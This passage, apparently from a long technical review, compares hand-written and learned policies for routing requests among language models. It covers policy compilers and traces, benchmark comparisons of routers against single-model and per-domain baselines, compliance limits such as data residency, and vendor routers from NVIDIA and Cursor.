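| Attempt to bypass the model's safety rules | 0.0000 | Deny above 0.50 |
| Personal data | 0.0000 | Deny above 0.60 |
| Similarity to typical Jira requests | 0.7465 | Must exceed 0.70 |
| Jira's share, compared with Slack | 0.9983 | Must exceed 0.5 |
| User has permission to use Jira | True | Must be true |

The share in the fourth row shows how clearly the request is meant for Jira and not for Slack, a messaging service. The request's similarity to typical Slack messages was only 0.1113. The policy divides the difference between the two similarities by a "temperature" of 0.1, which exaggerates it, and converts the result into a share:

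1 / (1 + e^(−(0.7465 − 0.1113) / 0.1)) = 0.9983

The trace, which serves as the route log, also contains the time, the thresholds crossed, the branch taken ("allow_jira"), the policy version and a fingerprint of the source file. If the team keeps that file in version control, an investigator can find the exact policy that produced a bad decision and who last edited the relevant line. The compiler generates the trace and the routing logic from the same source, so the trace can't describe a different tree from the one that ran.

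### What the compiler can prove

The language has no loops, recursion or stored values that change, so it is too weak for general programming but simple enough to analyse completely. The compiler can prove that every signal and model named in the policy exists, and that every request reaches a decision, because each tree must end with an "else" branch. It can also flag rules that will never apply. For example, if one rule sends all requests containing "refund" to model A, a lower rule that sends requests containing "refund" from premium customers to model B will never apply, because the first rule already catches those requests.

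What the compiler can prove depends on the signals. Keywords and permissions are either present or absent, so it can check every combination. For similarity scores, it has to make assumptions about how the embedding model arranges texts, and it needs access to that model while compiling, which most release processes don't provide. It can't inspect the internals of a learned classifier, so the team can only run test cases for those signals.

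The compiler's listed guarantee that at most one signal in a competing group fires depends on the threshold and the temperature. With two signals and a threshold of 0.5, it always holds because the shares add up to 1. With three signals, the theorem allows any threshold above one third, but only as the temperature approaches zero. At a temperature of 0.1, similarities of 0.75, 0.74 and 0.20 become shares of about 0.52, 0.47 and 0.002, so two signals clear a threshold of 0.34.

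A more serious limit is that the compiler can't check whether a score is right. If a detector gives a real attack a score of 0.05, the request passes and the trace shows no problem. Chen, Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and their own tuning shows how easily thresholds go wrong. They set the similarity threshold at 0.78 using placeholder detectors. When they switched to real models, several tests failed because the new scores fell between 0.70 and 0.75. The detector for personal data also flagged place names. The old thresholds were logically consistent, so only the test cases could expose the problem.

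A hand-written policy that reads learned signals needs labelled test cases, and someone has to rerun them whenever a detector changes. This weakens the claim that hand-written policies need no labelled data. People write by hand only the rule that turns the scores into a decision. Chen, Liu and colleagues wrote a position paper and report no measurements on real traffic. They grant that ordinary Python code could do everything the language does, and they don't recommend the language for a lone developer or for a system with one model and one tool.

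### What learned controllers are compared with

Another argument for hand-written rules is that the learned alternative may be weaker than it looks. *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) examines a neighbouring field, in which controllers decide how many copies of a cloud service to run and which machine does which job. Researchers have trained such controllers by reward for over a decade, but companies still mostly use engineered rules, sometimes with a learned component. Khilji and colleagues argue that the research can't show whether learning would do better, because it seldom tests learned controllers against the ones companies use.

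Their clearest case is an autoscaler that Rossi and colleagues published in 2019. The simulator for it comes with a simple threshold rule. Khilji and colleagues compared the learned controller with that rule, and then with their own version of the standard autoscaler in Kubernetes, the most widely deployed system for running cloud services. The table gives the learned controller's advantage in cost units, so a negative number means that the rule was cheaper:

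| Condition | Against the simple rule | Against the Kubernetes-style rule |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | −85.8 | −31.6 |
| Readings arrive 10 seconds late | +965.1 | +23.0 |
| Some jobs run far longer than usual | −106.0 | −52.4 |
| Deliberately corrupted readings | −91.0 | −36.8 |

When readings arrived late, the simple rule swung between too many copies and too few. The Kubernetes-style rule stayed steady because it ignores small deviations and waits five minutes before removing copies, and the learned controller's lead shrank about 42-fold. With less cautious settings, the Kubernetes-style rule outperformed the learned controller in that condition too.

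This doesn't show that rules beat learning, because Decima, a learned scheduler in the same study, beat a stronger hand-written scheduler in all four conditions. However, Decima's released code can't reproduce the 21% improvement people cite it for. The simple rule in the table was also written by hand. It was the cheapest of the three in normal conditions, but its performance collapsed when the data came late, so a crude rule can be fragile in ways a quick test won't reveal.

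The study didn't cover language models, so applying it to them is an argument by analogy. The analogy does suggest checking whether the losing method in any routing comparison is one a competent team would have used. Khalil's test has the same weakness, this time in favor of the hand-written route, because it compares that route only with the most expensive model in its pool.

### Anthropic's advice since 2024

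Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (December 2024) became a standard reference for people who prefer fixed workflows. It told developers to find the simplest solution possible, and said that one well-prepared model call is enough for many applications. It recommended fixed workflows for well-defined tasks that need more, and agents only for problems whose steps nobody can predict.

The newer *Common workflow patterns for AI agents*, which Anthropic published in March 2026, takes the same position. It recommends that developers try a single agent call first and, if that falls short, run steps in sequence by default. They should run steps in parallel only when speed is the problem and the steps are independent, and add a loop of criticism and revision only if they can measure the improvement. The advice is based on work with dozens of teams rather than a published experiment. Still, Anthropic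 charges by the token, so recommending fewer calls goes against its immediate commercial interest.

By June 2026 Anthropic was also promoting workflows that Claude writes itself. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) introduces these workflows as scripts that start other agents and can choose a model for each. It argues that static workflows tend to be generic because they have to cover every edge case, whereas Claude can now write one to fit the task. It also warns that these workflows often use more tokens, and that most ordinary coding jobs don't need five reviewers.

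Some advantages of fixed workflows remain after this change. According to Anthropic's documentation, users can read the script, compare it with an earlier run's script, and save it to run again. The script isn't allowed to read the clock or draw random numbers, so that a relaunched run repeats the same calls. Once someone has saved and reviewed it, the script is a fixed workflow written by a model.

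### When one choice is enough

The main objection to hand-written routes is that a single setting overspends on easy requests, underspends on hard ones, or both. Lei, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reply in *Model routing is an evaluation problem* that this depends on the workload, though they work for Mercor, which sells evaluations, and give few figures. They say most tasks for an internal support agent are about equally hard, so one well-chosen model is enough. On one such workload on their platform, several mid-priced models scored within a few points of the most expensive one at a fraction of its cost. A software engineering agent, by contrast, may fix one line in the morning and debug a failing distributed system in the afternoon, so any single model will be inefficient for part of its work.

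Invented numbers make the difference clearer. Suppose again that a cheap model costs 1 unit per request and a strong one 10. At the first company, the cheap model has a 90% chance on every request and the strong one 92%. No router can help there by picking out hard requests, because there aren't any. At the second company, both models get 97% of the easy requests right, but a fifth of requests are hard, and on those the cheap model gets 30% right and the strong one 80%:

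| Policy at the second company | Right, of 100 | Cost in units |
|---|---|---|
| Always cheap | 83.6 | 100 |
| Random fifth to the strong model | 85.6 | 280 |
| Hard fifth to the strong model | 93.6 | 280 |
| Always strong | 93.6 | 1,000 |

If the hard fifth are all about network outages, adding one line to a table is enough to get the whole gain. If nothing in the request distinguishes them, neither a table nor a learned classifier that reads only the request will do better than the random row. Lei and colleagues give the example of "Fix the failing login flow", which could mean a one-line change or three hours of investigation. The policy then needs evidence from later in the task, such as a failed test or the phase of work.

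A team can find out which case it is in by grading every candidate model on the team's own requests, as Lei and colleagues recommend. It should then group the requests by features a rule could observe, such as task type or phase, and find the cheapest adequate model for each group. If that model differs between groups, a table that assigns a model to each group will save money. If it is the same for every group, a rule based on those groups can't improve on always using that model. But if results still vary widely within the groups, the team should look for better signals, and a learned router becomes worth testing against the table.

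Each model should attempt each request several times, because after a single try the team could mistake luck for a difference that a router can exploit. For example, if two models each have an independent 80% chance of solving any request, at least one of them will solve 96% of requests on a single try. Grading is the expensive part, since only people who know the work can decide what counts as an adequate answer. A team can release a hand-written route without doing any of this, but it won't know whether the route is good.

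## Two further positions: learned choice within fixed limits, and one model that decides for itself

A team that tests a learned router against its table of rules can also use both. People write rules for which models a request may reach and which checks its answer must pass, and the router uses a learned score to choose among the remaining options. Some developers would instead drop the router and give every request to one capable model that decides which steps to take and how much effort to spend.

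### The layers in order

The case for combining rules and learning is that routing involves two kinds of decision. Whether a better answer is worth three extra cents is a trade-off that data can inform. Whether a bank may send a customer's details abroad is a legal question, and no saving changes the answer. A policy built on this distinction works through five layers:

1. Remove the models that this request may not use, because of where they run, who provides them or what they can't do (read images, for example).
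2. Set the minimum checks, such as a test suite for generated code, a person's approval for a large refund, or a full check on a random sample of answers.
3. Rank the remaining models by a learned score, which may add checks but not remove any.
4. Log the excluded models, the scores and the final choice.
5. If the router fails or returns something invalid, use a fixed default.

Parts of this scheme already exist. GitHub's *Enterprise teams model policy targeting in public preview* (2026) describes a filter for its coding assistant that lets administrators set a baseline of models for the whole company and grant extra ones to particular teams. Olowe and Chitnis (2026), in *Policy-Governed LLM Routing with Intent Matching for Instrument Laboratories*, built most of the other layers for university electronics labs. Their router compares a student's question with a library of expected ones, checks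 the lab's policy and budget, picks a model and logs the reason. Under the strictest setting, a student who wants a complete solution has to wait for a teaching assistant's approval. The ranking layer isn't learned, because it follows instructors' recommendations.

The filter has to run before the router because the router also reads the request. If the router is a model on a foreign server, the data leaves the country before any later layer can block it. *ComplianceGate* (Dey, 2026) therefore puts a small classifier on the company's private network, ahead of any language model. The classifier labels each request by complexity and by whether it contains personal data, and requests with personal data go only to local models. When the classifier's confidence is below 80%, the system treats the request as complex and personal, which sends it down the most restrictive route.

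### Limits and weights

For each request x, the policy picks a model m and a level of checking v:

maximise expected U(x, m, v), subject to m ∈ A(x) and v ≥ v₀(x)

Here U is the utility from the first section with the cost of checking added, A(x) is the set of permitted models and v₀(x) is the minimum level of checking. The alternative is to fold the limits into the reward as one more weight, μ:

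maximise expected U(x, m, v) − μ × probability of a breach

A penalty and a fixed limit can have the same effect when a breach is certain. Checking costs aside, U can't vary by more than 1, so any μ above 1 rules the model out. The two differ when a breach is only possible. Suppose a foreign model would raise U by 0.05 on a request with a 3% chance of containing personal data. At μ = 1 the expected penalty is 0.03, so the router sends the request abroad. Doubling μ would stop that, but a request with the same risk and a gain of 0.07 would still go abroad. A fixed limit also needs someone to decide how much risk is too much, say 1%, but no gain in U can override it. *Latency-Quality Routing for Functionally Equivalent Tools in LLM Agents* (2026) raises the same objection to additive rewards for choosing among tool providers, since a fast provider with poor results can still have the highest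 total.

Some routers adjust the weight during training. *PROTEUS* (2026) starts from an accuracy target, raises the weight when a batch of requests falls short and lowers it when a batch does better. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) does much the same with a budget for reasoning tokens. It doesn't guarantee that the router will meet the budget in the best possible way, because the standard proofs assume a convex problem and training a neural router isn't convex.

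These methods control averages, which is fine for money because lower spending on one day can offset higher spending on another. *ParetoBandit* (2026) lets the operator cap the average cost per request while the router keeps learning under the cap. *SeqRoute* (2026) applies a budget to a whole conversation and ends the session when the budget runs out. It also subtracts 5 points for running out, while a single answer can earn at most 1 point.

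But if customer records must stay in the country, keeping nine there doesn't make up for sending one abroad. Even *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies* (2026), which sets an explicit ceiling on the error rate, limits errors across all requests and not on any particular one. It routes exam questions between a small fast model and a larger one in "thinking" mode, and sets the threshold using 5,000 labelled questions separate from the 5,000 used for training.

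### What a limit costs

In the earlier example of 100 requests, the router sent 40 to the strong model and got 84 right for 460 units. Suppose a new rule moves ten of the other 60 requests from the cheap model to the strong one. Each costs 9 units more, so the total rises by 90 units to 550. The cheap model gets 50 of those 60 right, and the strong model would get 53 at its usual success rates, so moving ten typical requests adds about half a correct answer on average. At λ = 0.1, U falls by only 0.0045 from its starting value of 0.71.

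A limit in the other direction can lower U more. Suppose the cheap model is the only local one, and a data rule keeps ten of the 40 harder-looking requests on it. The cheap model would get 20 of those 40 right and the strong one 34, so keeping ten on the cheap model loses about 3.5 correct answers. The bill falls by 90 units, but U still falls by 0.0225, five times as much as under the previous limit. An operator with graded sample requests can work this out before adopting the rule.

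### Switchyard and Cursor's router

In August 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA released Switchyard, an open-source routing library for agents. NVIDIA's *Overview* lists four strategies:

- a random split between a strong and a weak model, for tests
- a language model that classifies each request
- a "stage router" that reads the agent's recent tool activity
- an "escalation router" that starts every task on the weak model and moves it up when a judging model detects trouble

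None of these trains on the operator's data, so none is a learned router in the sense used here. NVIDIA has also described a trained "prefill" router, which predicts each model's chance of success from a language model's internal state. The release covered in Classmethod's *I tried NeMo Switchyard v0.2.0 reborn in Rust* did not yet include it.

The fixed limits sit in a separate gateway called Relay. As NVIDIA's *Switchyard Configuration* explains, the operator lists every permitted target in Relay, which also holds the passwords for the providers. Switchyard proposes a target, and Relay sends the request only if the proposal exactly matches a target on the list. If the proposal is malformed or exceeds the time limit, which is 25 milliseconds by default, Relay uses a trusted default model. That model depends on the request's technical format, not its contents, so any request in that format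 must be allowed to reach it. The operator also decides how much of the request Switchyard sees, from a bare summary to the full text.

An observe-only mode records what the router would have chosen while the default handles all the traffic. This is an easy way to collect evidence about the router before relying on it. But the integration is experimental, and NVIDIA's *Switchyard (Deprecated)* announces a replacement in Relay 0.8.

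NVIDIA claims, from internal benchmarks, that Switchyard keeps frontier-level accuracy at nearly a third of the cost of running Claude Opus 4.8 alone. Patience (2026), in *Who Decides Which Model Runs?*, objects that no cost-sensitive team runs Opus for every step. He also points out that in NVIDIA's data, adding one cheap model cut the cost from about $180 to $95, and adding two more cut it only to $72. Nearly four fifths of the saving therefore came from the first cheap model, which fits Wang and colleagues' finding that two or three well-chosen models are enough.

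NVIDIA reports that its partner LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, cut costs by 74% on 145 tasks but lost about 6 points of accuracy. Another partner, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, cut costs by about 28% and lost 2.8 points.

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, says it trained its router's classifier on more than 600,000 live requests, with user satisfaction as the reward. It counts developers as satisfied if they move on to the next feature and dissatisfied if they correct the agent. Administrators can block models and restrict which trade-offs between cost and quality their teams may select, and the router chooses within those limits.

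Cursor warns in its documentation that blocking too many models can disable the router. In August 2026 it required customers to allow Grok 4.5, because the router needs a capable cheap model. By default, Cursor hides which model answered.

The savings are again the maker's claims, and they depend heavily on the model and measure used for comparison. Cursor says its "Intelligence" mode comes close to the satisfaction ratings of Anthropic's Fable at about 60% lower cost. The mode cost $6.76 per commit (a saved change to the code), compared with $12.69 for Fable 5 and $7.34 for Opus 4.8, which makes it 47% cheaper than Fable but only 8% cheaper than Opus.

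### Who keeps the limits right

Someone has to write and maintain all this. Olowe and Chitnis estimate that an instructor needs two to three hours to write a library of 80 to 100 questions for one lab. In their replay of 100 curated queries, routing cost $0.087 in tokens, against $0.26 for sending everything to the premium model. With that saving of about $0.17 per 100 queries, recovering even two hours of work at $30 an hour would take about 35,000 queries. The reason to use their system is therefore control over how much help students get, which they tested only in simulation.

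New models and prices can make any routing policy out of date. A list of permitted models is safer than most policies because a new model goes unused until someone adds it. But if a provider moves its servers abroad, the list becomes wrong and nothing in the router will detect the change.

A limit may also depend on a learned classifier, which makes it only as reliable as that classifier. Dey first says that the design eliminates data-residency violations, then concedes that a misclassified request could cause one. The reported accuracy is 99.2%, with near-perfect detection of personal data. The 80% threshold only catches mistakes the classifier is unsure about. The classifier reads only the first 128 tokens, so it would miss a customer's name at the end of a long message. Intel's *Release Notes* (2026) describe a router in which one of the "rules" is a small language model that sorts messages.

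Operators can avoid some of this by using facts the application already has, such as which system sent a request. If every request from the payroll system stays local regardless of its text, a classifier error can't send one elsewhere.

### One model playing every part

The argument for using a single model starts with the extra computation that routing can cause. As a model reads text, it stores intermediate results for each token in a *KV cache* so that it doesn't have to process the same text again at the next step. A different model can't use these results because its internal numbers are different. NVIDIA's *Sticky Routing* acknowledges that switching models mid-conversation throws the cache away, and offers an option to keep a conversation on one tier.

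Suppose a task has three steps, starts with 1,000 tokens and grows by 500 after each of the first two steps. One model has to process 1,000 + 500 + 500 = 2,000 tokens. Three different models have to process 1,000 + 1,500 + 2,000 = 4,500. Reading the cache usually isn't free. *The State of Model Routing* (Yan, Abdallah and colleagues, 2026), a write-up of a conference panel, describes a set-up in which cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price. At that rate, the 2,500 tokens the single model reads from its cache cost as much as 250 uncached ones. This brings its total to the equivalent of 2,250 tokens, half the cost of using three models.

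In many multi-agent workflows, the "agents" are one model with different instructions, such as a writer and a reviewer. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) compares running such workflows as separate calls with running them as one continuous conversation in which the model plays each role in turn. It proves that the two give the same distribution of results if each role sees the same history, the tools behave predictably and both versions share any randomness. In the paper's experiments, the single conversation carried more history than the separate calls did, so results could differ.

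The workflows came from AFlow, an existing program that designs them automatically, and from the researchers' own program, OneFlow. OneFlow starts with a single plain call. In each of 20 rounds, one model proposes an improved workflow, another trims it to save money, and the program tests the result on a fifth of the dataset. It keeps the workflow with the best weighted score of performance minus cost. GPT-4o mini then carries out the steps. Across six benchmarks in coding, mathematics and question answering, the averages and totals are:

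| Workflow | Run as | Average score | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFlow | Separate agents | 78.9 | $6.28 |
| AFlow | One conversation | 77.7 | $4.09 |
| OneFlow | Separate agents | 79.0 | $2.14 |
| OneFlow | One conversation | 79.4 | $1.71 |

The averages mix different measures, so they are only a rough guide. They also obscure one clear loss. AFlow's score on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, fell from 72.1 to 68.4 when it ran in a single conversation. About nine tenths of the drop in cost from $6.28 to $1.71 comes from OneFlow's leaner workflows, and the rest comes from using one conversation.

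The savings from caching are also simulated. The researchers couldn't control the cache behind GPT-4o mini, so they calculated what an ideal one would save. They measured actual speed only with Qwen-3 8B, a small open model. Using one conversation with that model cut AFlow's time per problem from 55.0 to 53.5 seconds but raised OneFlow's from 4.3 to 4.8 seconds.

The cache argument doesn't apply to mixed pools, where each model has to process the history separately. Mixing models could still be worthwhile if their strengths differ enough. In a pilot, AFlow designed workflows that combined GPT-4o mini with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Compared with the best single-model workflow on each benchmark, the mixed workflows scored 2 to 5 points lower on three, the same on one and less than half a point higher on two. But both models are small, and the researchers say the automatic design was far from perfect,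 so the pilot can't show whether pairing a cheap model with a frontier one is worthwhile.

The search had also fixed the single model's steps beforehand, so the model didn't decide anything for itself. Without those steps, a plain call to GPT-4o mini averaged only 72.9. This is good evidence for running one model through a well-designed workflow, but hardly any evidence for letting the model choose the workflow.

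### Leaving the decision to the model

Support for having one model decide for itself comes mostly from developers' statements. Business Standard reports that GPT-5.6 has an "ultra" setting in which it can coordinate several agents on heavy tasks. Walden Yan of Cognition said on a panel that recent frontier models are increasingly good at delegating. However, a model that delegates to cheaper ones is an orchestrator, and the cache problem recurs in its pool of models. Tanay Varshney described Flextron, a design in which one model uses more or less of its own network depending on the task, so the choice of effort happens inside the model. He still expects a separate layer to keep arbitrating between models, since no model has full information about how the others behave.

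Alex Atallah of OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, also made a good argument on the panel for a strong default model. He said that Opus did about three times better than Haiku, which is much cheaper per token, on a set of command-line tasks called Terminal-Bench, and at a tenth of the total cost. He explained that a small model can waste huge numbers of tokens on an unfamiliar task without making progress. He didn't specify the versions or how he counted the cost, so the figures are hard to rely on, but his explanation is plausible.

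Price is still the obvious objection. In the example of 100 requests, always using the strong model cost more than twice as much as using the router and produced only 3 more correct answers. A model that thinks less about easy requests uses fewer tokens, but the price per token stays the same.

Depending on one provider is also a risk. Fortune's *Why every company wants an AI model router right now* (2026) gives a secondhand account of a Fortune 500 technology chief who learned late on a Friday that a model behind a critical process might be unavailable on Monday. A company with a router and a tested alternative can switch models.

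For fixed limits, the main objection to one model that decides for itself is that the decision happens inside the model. By the time the model classifies a request as sensitive, it has already processed it, so a rule about where data may go has to apply before the request reaches the model. An operator can still restrict the model's tools and require tests on its output, but whether the model puts enough effort into each request depends on its own estimate of the difficulty. Yan said on the panel that small models are unreliable at detecting when a task is beyond their ability, which is why Cognition keeps a frontier model supervising them.

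## Do learned routers choose models better than simple baselines?

A learned router needs graded answers, engineering time and regular updates, so it is worth building only if it beats simpler policies. The obvious ones are to always use the best single model, or to use a table that assigns one model to each type of request. A nearest-neighbour router is nearly as simple, but it counts as learned here because its choices come from graded answers. In the large comparisons published in 2026, good routers usually beat the best single model, though often by only a few points. They showed no clear advantage over nearest-neighbour routers, and it is doubtful whether they beat a well-made table.

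### Ten routers and 33 models

*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten routers on 21 datasets covering maths, code, logic, factual knowledge, emotion recognition, instruction following and tool use. It used about 390,000 graded answers from 33 models. Nine of the routers trained on 70% of the questions and chose models for the other 30%, over five random splits. The tenth was a commercial product.

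Twenty of the models are small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and for these the only aim was accuracy. The averages over 15 datasets were:

| Policy | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 48.79 |
| Best single model (Qwen3-8B) | 68.01 |
| Best router (Avengers) | 71.94 |
| Best model for each dataset, in hindsight | 73.10 |
| Oracle | 91.64 |

Avengers beat the best single model by 3.9 points. Like UniRoute, it chooses a model based on how well each one did on clusters of similar questions, so there is no neural network to train. Model-SAT has about 14 billion trainable parameters, which makes the router larger than any model in the pool, and it scored 71.88. RouterDC, with about 7 billion, scored 61.33, well below Qwen3-8B alone.

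Sending each dataset to the model that did best on it scored 73.10, higher than any router. This policy needs only a 15-row table. Li and colleagues suggest that much of the routers' gain may come from telling maths from code rather than from judging individual questions. If so, a table with one model per domain could capture most of that gain.

The 73.10 figure favours the policy in two ways, though. It uses the test results to pick the winners, which matters most on small datasets such as AIME, a maths contest with 60 questions. It also assumes that the policy is given the dataset each question comes from, whereas the routers had to work from the text.

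*Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) removed most of the hindsight by choosing one of eight small models for each of four datasets without looking at the test labels. These fixed choices averaged 69.9% accuracy and matched the best model in hindsight on every dataset. The best of a dozen routers averaged 71.9%, a lead of about 22 of 1,100 questions.

### Flagship models at different prices

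The other 13 models in the study by Li and colleagues are flagships from 2025 with very different prices. GPT-5 was the best single model. The costs below are for answering the test questions, of which there were about 3,700:

| Policy | Average score (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| HybridLLM | 57.6 | $19 |
| FrugalGPT | 59.7 | $59 |
| GPT-5 alone | 66.0 | $126 |
| RouteLLM | 67.7 | $111 |
| GraphRouter, set for accuracy | 67.8 | $150 |
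| Avengers-Pro, set for accuracy | 68.6 | $124 |
| GPT-5 with three exceptions | 68.8 | $104 |
| Best model for each dataset, in hindsight | 69.2 | $126 |
| Oracle | 85.7 | $23 |

Avengers-Pro, a version of Avengers that also weighs cost, improved on GPT-5 by 2.6 points, or 4% in relative terms. At a different setting, it matched GPT-5's accuracy at 31.7% lower cost. HybridLLM and FrugalGPT, which here chose between GPT-5 and the much cheaper Qwen3-235B, saved money but lost 6 to 8 points. RouteLLM chose between the same two models and beat GPT-5 on both accuracy and cost, so having only two models to choose from doesn't alone explain the lost points.

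The row with three exceptions is calculated from the published results for each dataset and was not tested as a router. It sends software bugs to Claude Sonnet 4, short factual questions and open-ended instructions to Qwen3-235B, and everything else to GPT-5. This rule would have been cheaper and slightly more accurate than Avengers-Pro at its most accurate setting.

It has the benefit of hindsight too, but the reasons for the exceptions are easy to see. Claude solved 35% of the bugs and GPT-5 solved 17%, a difference that a team would probably notice after trying 50 of them. On the other two kinds of request, Qwen3-235B was a few points better than GPT-5 at less than 3% of the cost, so using it would have been justified even if the two had tied.

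Avengers-Pro also had some advantage because Li and colleagues ran it at 101 settings and used the test results to pick the most accurate one and the cheapest one that still matched GPT-5. Several of them had developed Avengers-Pro, but they released the data, so others can check the ranking.

The commercial router in the comparison, from OpenRouter, scored 24.7% below GPT-5, but its average leaves out the tool-use dataset. On the nine datasets they share, OpenRouter averaged 49.7 and GPT-5 65.6, a difference of 24.2%. OpenRouter is hard to compare with the other routers because it chose from its own pool of models, which customers couldn't change. But that pool included GPT-5, so the router could have matched GPT-5's score by choosing it every time. On the same nine datasets, Qwen3-235B alone averaged 57.6 for about $3, while OpenRouter's choices cost $82. In a more recent test by Wang and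 colleagues, commercial routers did no better than a random choice between two good models, which suggests that OpenRouter's result wasn't a fluke.

### Twenty-one methods with nearly the same score

Lu and colleagues compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. They tuned each method separately and tried it with up to six embedding models, so that no method would lose because of a bad set-up. Zooter, a trained router, had the best average accuracy at 77.01%, and nearest neighbours scored 76.95%. The average scores of the five best methods were within 0.22 points of each other, and none of the differences the researchers could test among those five was statistically significant.

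The simple methods had similar accuracy to the learned routers, and they also did well when cost was taken into account. With λ at 0.7, which puts most of the weight on price, nearest neighbours had the highest utility on four of the five benchmarks.

Nearest neighbours use the same graded answers as the trained routers, so the near-tie shows only that elaborate training adds little to those answers, not that learning is useless. The figures from Lu and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much routing adds to the best single model. Depending on the benchmark, the best routers fell 10.6 to 29.4 points short of the oracle, and the best single models fell 11.4 to 37.2 points short. Routing therefore added at most 0.8 points on the benchmark where the single model came closest to the oracle, and at least 7.8 points where it was furthest away. The gain evidently depends far more on the pool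 of models and the questions than on the choice among good methods.

### Why the scores converge

Lu and colleagues call this pattern the routing plateau and attribute it to poor predictions of correctness. In their view, routers learn how strong each model is overall but not which model will get a particular request right. Knowing each model's overall strength is usually enough because several models can handle most requests, but it fails when only a few models can answer.

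To test the idea, they separated the requests that at most about 30% of the models in the pool answered correctly (at most three models in the smaller pools). On RouterBench, one of the five benchmarks, these hard requests were 13% of the total but accounted for 64% of the gap between the routers and the oracle. Across all five benchmarks, they accounted for between 53% and 81% of the gap. The routers also picked models in much the same proportions for hard requests as for all requests, even though the models that could answer the hard ones were spread more evenly over the pool.

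Part of this concentration follows from the definition. If eight of nine models can answer a request, a router is unlikely to pick the wrong one, so most of the gap has to come from requests that few models can answer. The unchanged proportions are better evidence, because a router that could identify hard requests and the models able to answer them would change its choices. Li and colleagues found the same weakness in their pool of small models. On questions that at most three of the 20 models got right, Avengers picked one of the correct models only 24.6% of the time.

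Some pairs of leading routers chose different models for up to 70% of requests, yet the typical difference in accuracy was about half a percentage point or less. Each router solved some requests that the other missed, in roughly equal numbers.

A natural objection is that the routers simply had too little data. Lu and colleagues tested this by enlarging one training set from 23,027 requests to 302,371, each with graded answers from nine models. They also used a larger embedding model and trained it together with the router, so that the embeddings could adapt to the task. The average gains over the original set-up, across eight routers, were:

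| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Larger embedding model | 0.13 |
| Training the embedding model too | 0.42 |
| More data | 0.47 |
| More data and training the embedding model | 1.19 |
| All three | 1.24 |

After all three changes, the eight routers averaged 69.38%, still 13.3 points below the oracle. Nearest neighbours reached the same accuracy with the extra data and the larger embedding model, but without training the embeddings. Thirteen times as many examples added only about one point, which counts against the hope, drawn from Sutton's essay, that learned routing will pull ahead once it has enough data.

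The experiment changed how routers learn from a request but not what information they receive. Lu and colleagues suggest also giving them the beginning of a model's answer, since an attempt may reveal difficulties that the question doesn't. That would make the router more like a cascade and add some of a cascade's extra cost.

### How much of the oracle gap is real

A gap of 10 to 30 points looks like a large opportunity, and Li and colleagues describe routing as far from its ceiling. But the oracle has hindsight and a router doesn't. Shihab and colleagues make the difference precise. Let Z stand for everything the router can see before it chooses, such as the text of the request. Then

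best possible router = average of the highest P(model is right | Z) in the pool

oracle = P(at least one model is right)

The oracle always scores at least as high as the best possible router, and it can score much higher. Suppose two models each have an independent 50% chance of answering each question correctly, and nothing in the text hints at which will succeed. The oracle gets 75% right, but every router gets 50%, however well it is trained, so no router can close any of the 25-point gap. If instead one model solved all the algebra questions and the other all the geometry questions, a router could match the oracle by getting everything right. We can't tell these cases apart from the oracle's score alone.

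Multiple-choice questions make the problem worse. If eight models guess independently among four options, at least one is right 90% of the time. In the small pool of Li and colleagues, the oracle scored 97% and the best small model 59% on GPQA, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions. Real models don't guess independently, but luck probably accounts for a good part of that 38-point gap.

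To check for luck, Lu and colleagues collected ten answers to each of 5,000 requests from each of nine models, and counted a model as correct on a request only if most of its answers were. The oracle fell from 82.7% to 81.7%, and about 93% of its gap to the best router remained. So the gap on that benchmark doesn't come mainly from models that succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. But the check can't detect a model that makes the same lucky guess every time, and it doesn't show that the request contains any clue about which model to choose.

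Shihab and colleagues also estimated how far routers close the gap between the best single model and the oracle. Their confidence intervals account for having chosen the best single model on the same test data. Treating that choice as fixed beforehand is a common mistake that makes the intervals too narrow. With the wider intervals, the gap was still reliably above zero on all four datasets, with estimates from 9.7 to 30.7 points. The best router recovered between 7.5% and 14.4% of it.

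| Dataset | Best single model (%) | Best router (%) | Oracle (%) | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 87.3 | 88.7 | 97.0 | 14.4% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 65.7 | 68.3 | 93.7 | 9.3% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 66.0 | 67.5 | 86.0 | 7.5% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 60.7 | 63.0 | 91.3 | 7.6% |

These gains are small enough to be due to chance. The researchers calculated a joint interval for the best of 11 policies, including three routers, and its lower end was zero on every dataset. Its upper end was between 12 and 21 points, so the data don't rule out a substantial gain either. The study used only 200 to 300 questions per dataset and no model larger than 7 billion parameters, so it provides little evidence for a company choosing between frontier models.

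The researchers also caution that a router's failure to find a pattern doesn't prove there is none, since a better router might find it. So nobody knows how much of the oracle gap routers can close. The results of Lu and colleagues suggest that little of the remaining gap is easy to close using the request alone, since so many methods levelled off at the same performance. Until a router exceeds that level, the oracle is a poor standard for judging routers, and the best single model and a domain table are better ones.

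### Requests the router hasn't seen before

Most of these tests drew training and test questions from the same datasets. A deployed router also has to handle distribution shift, when new requests differ from those it was trained on. For example, a company might add a product, or its customers might start asking about a new law.

In *Towards Fair and Comprehensive Evaluation of Routers in Collaborative LLM Systems*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how well routers that choose between a small local model and a large one in the cloud predict the small model's failures. Their score, AUROC, is the percentage chance that a router rates a request the small model gets wrong as more likely to fail than one it gets right. A score of 50 is no better than a coin toss.

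The routers were trained on general instructions, maths problems and academic questions. A small network that reads embeddings, which is close to the usual design, scored 59.5 on familiar kinds of request and 55.2 on unfamiliar ones, losing almost half of its advantage over a coin toss. On social science questions it scored 48.2, slightly worse than a coin toss. The researchers' own router, ProbeDirichlet, reads the small model's internal activations, and its score fell less, from 68.7 to 65.5.

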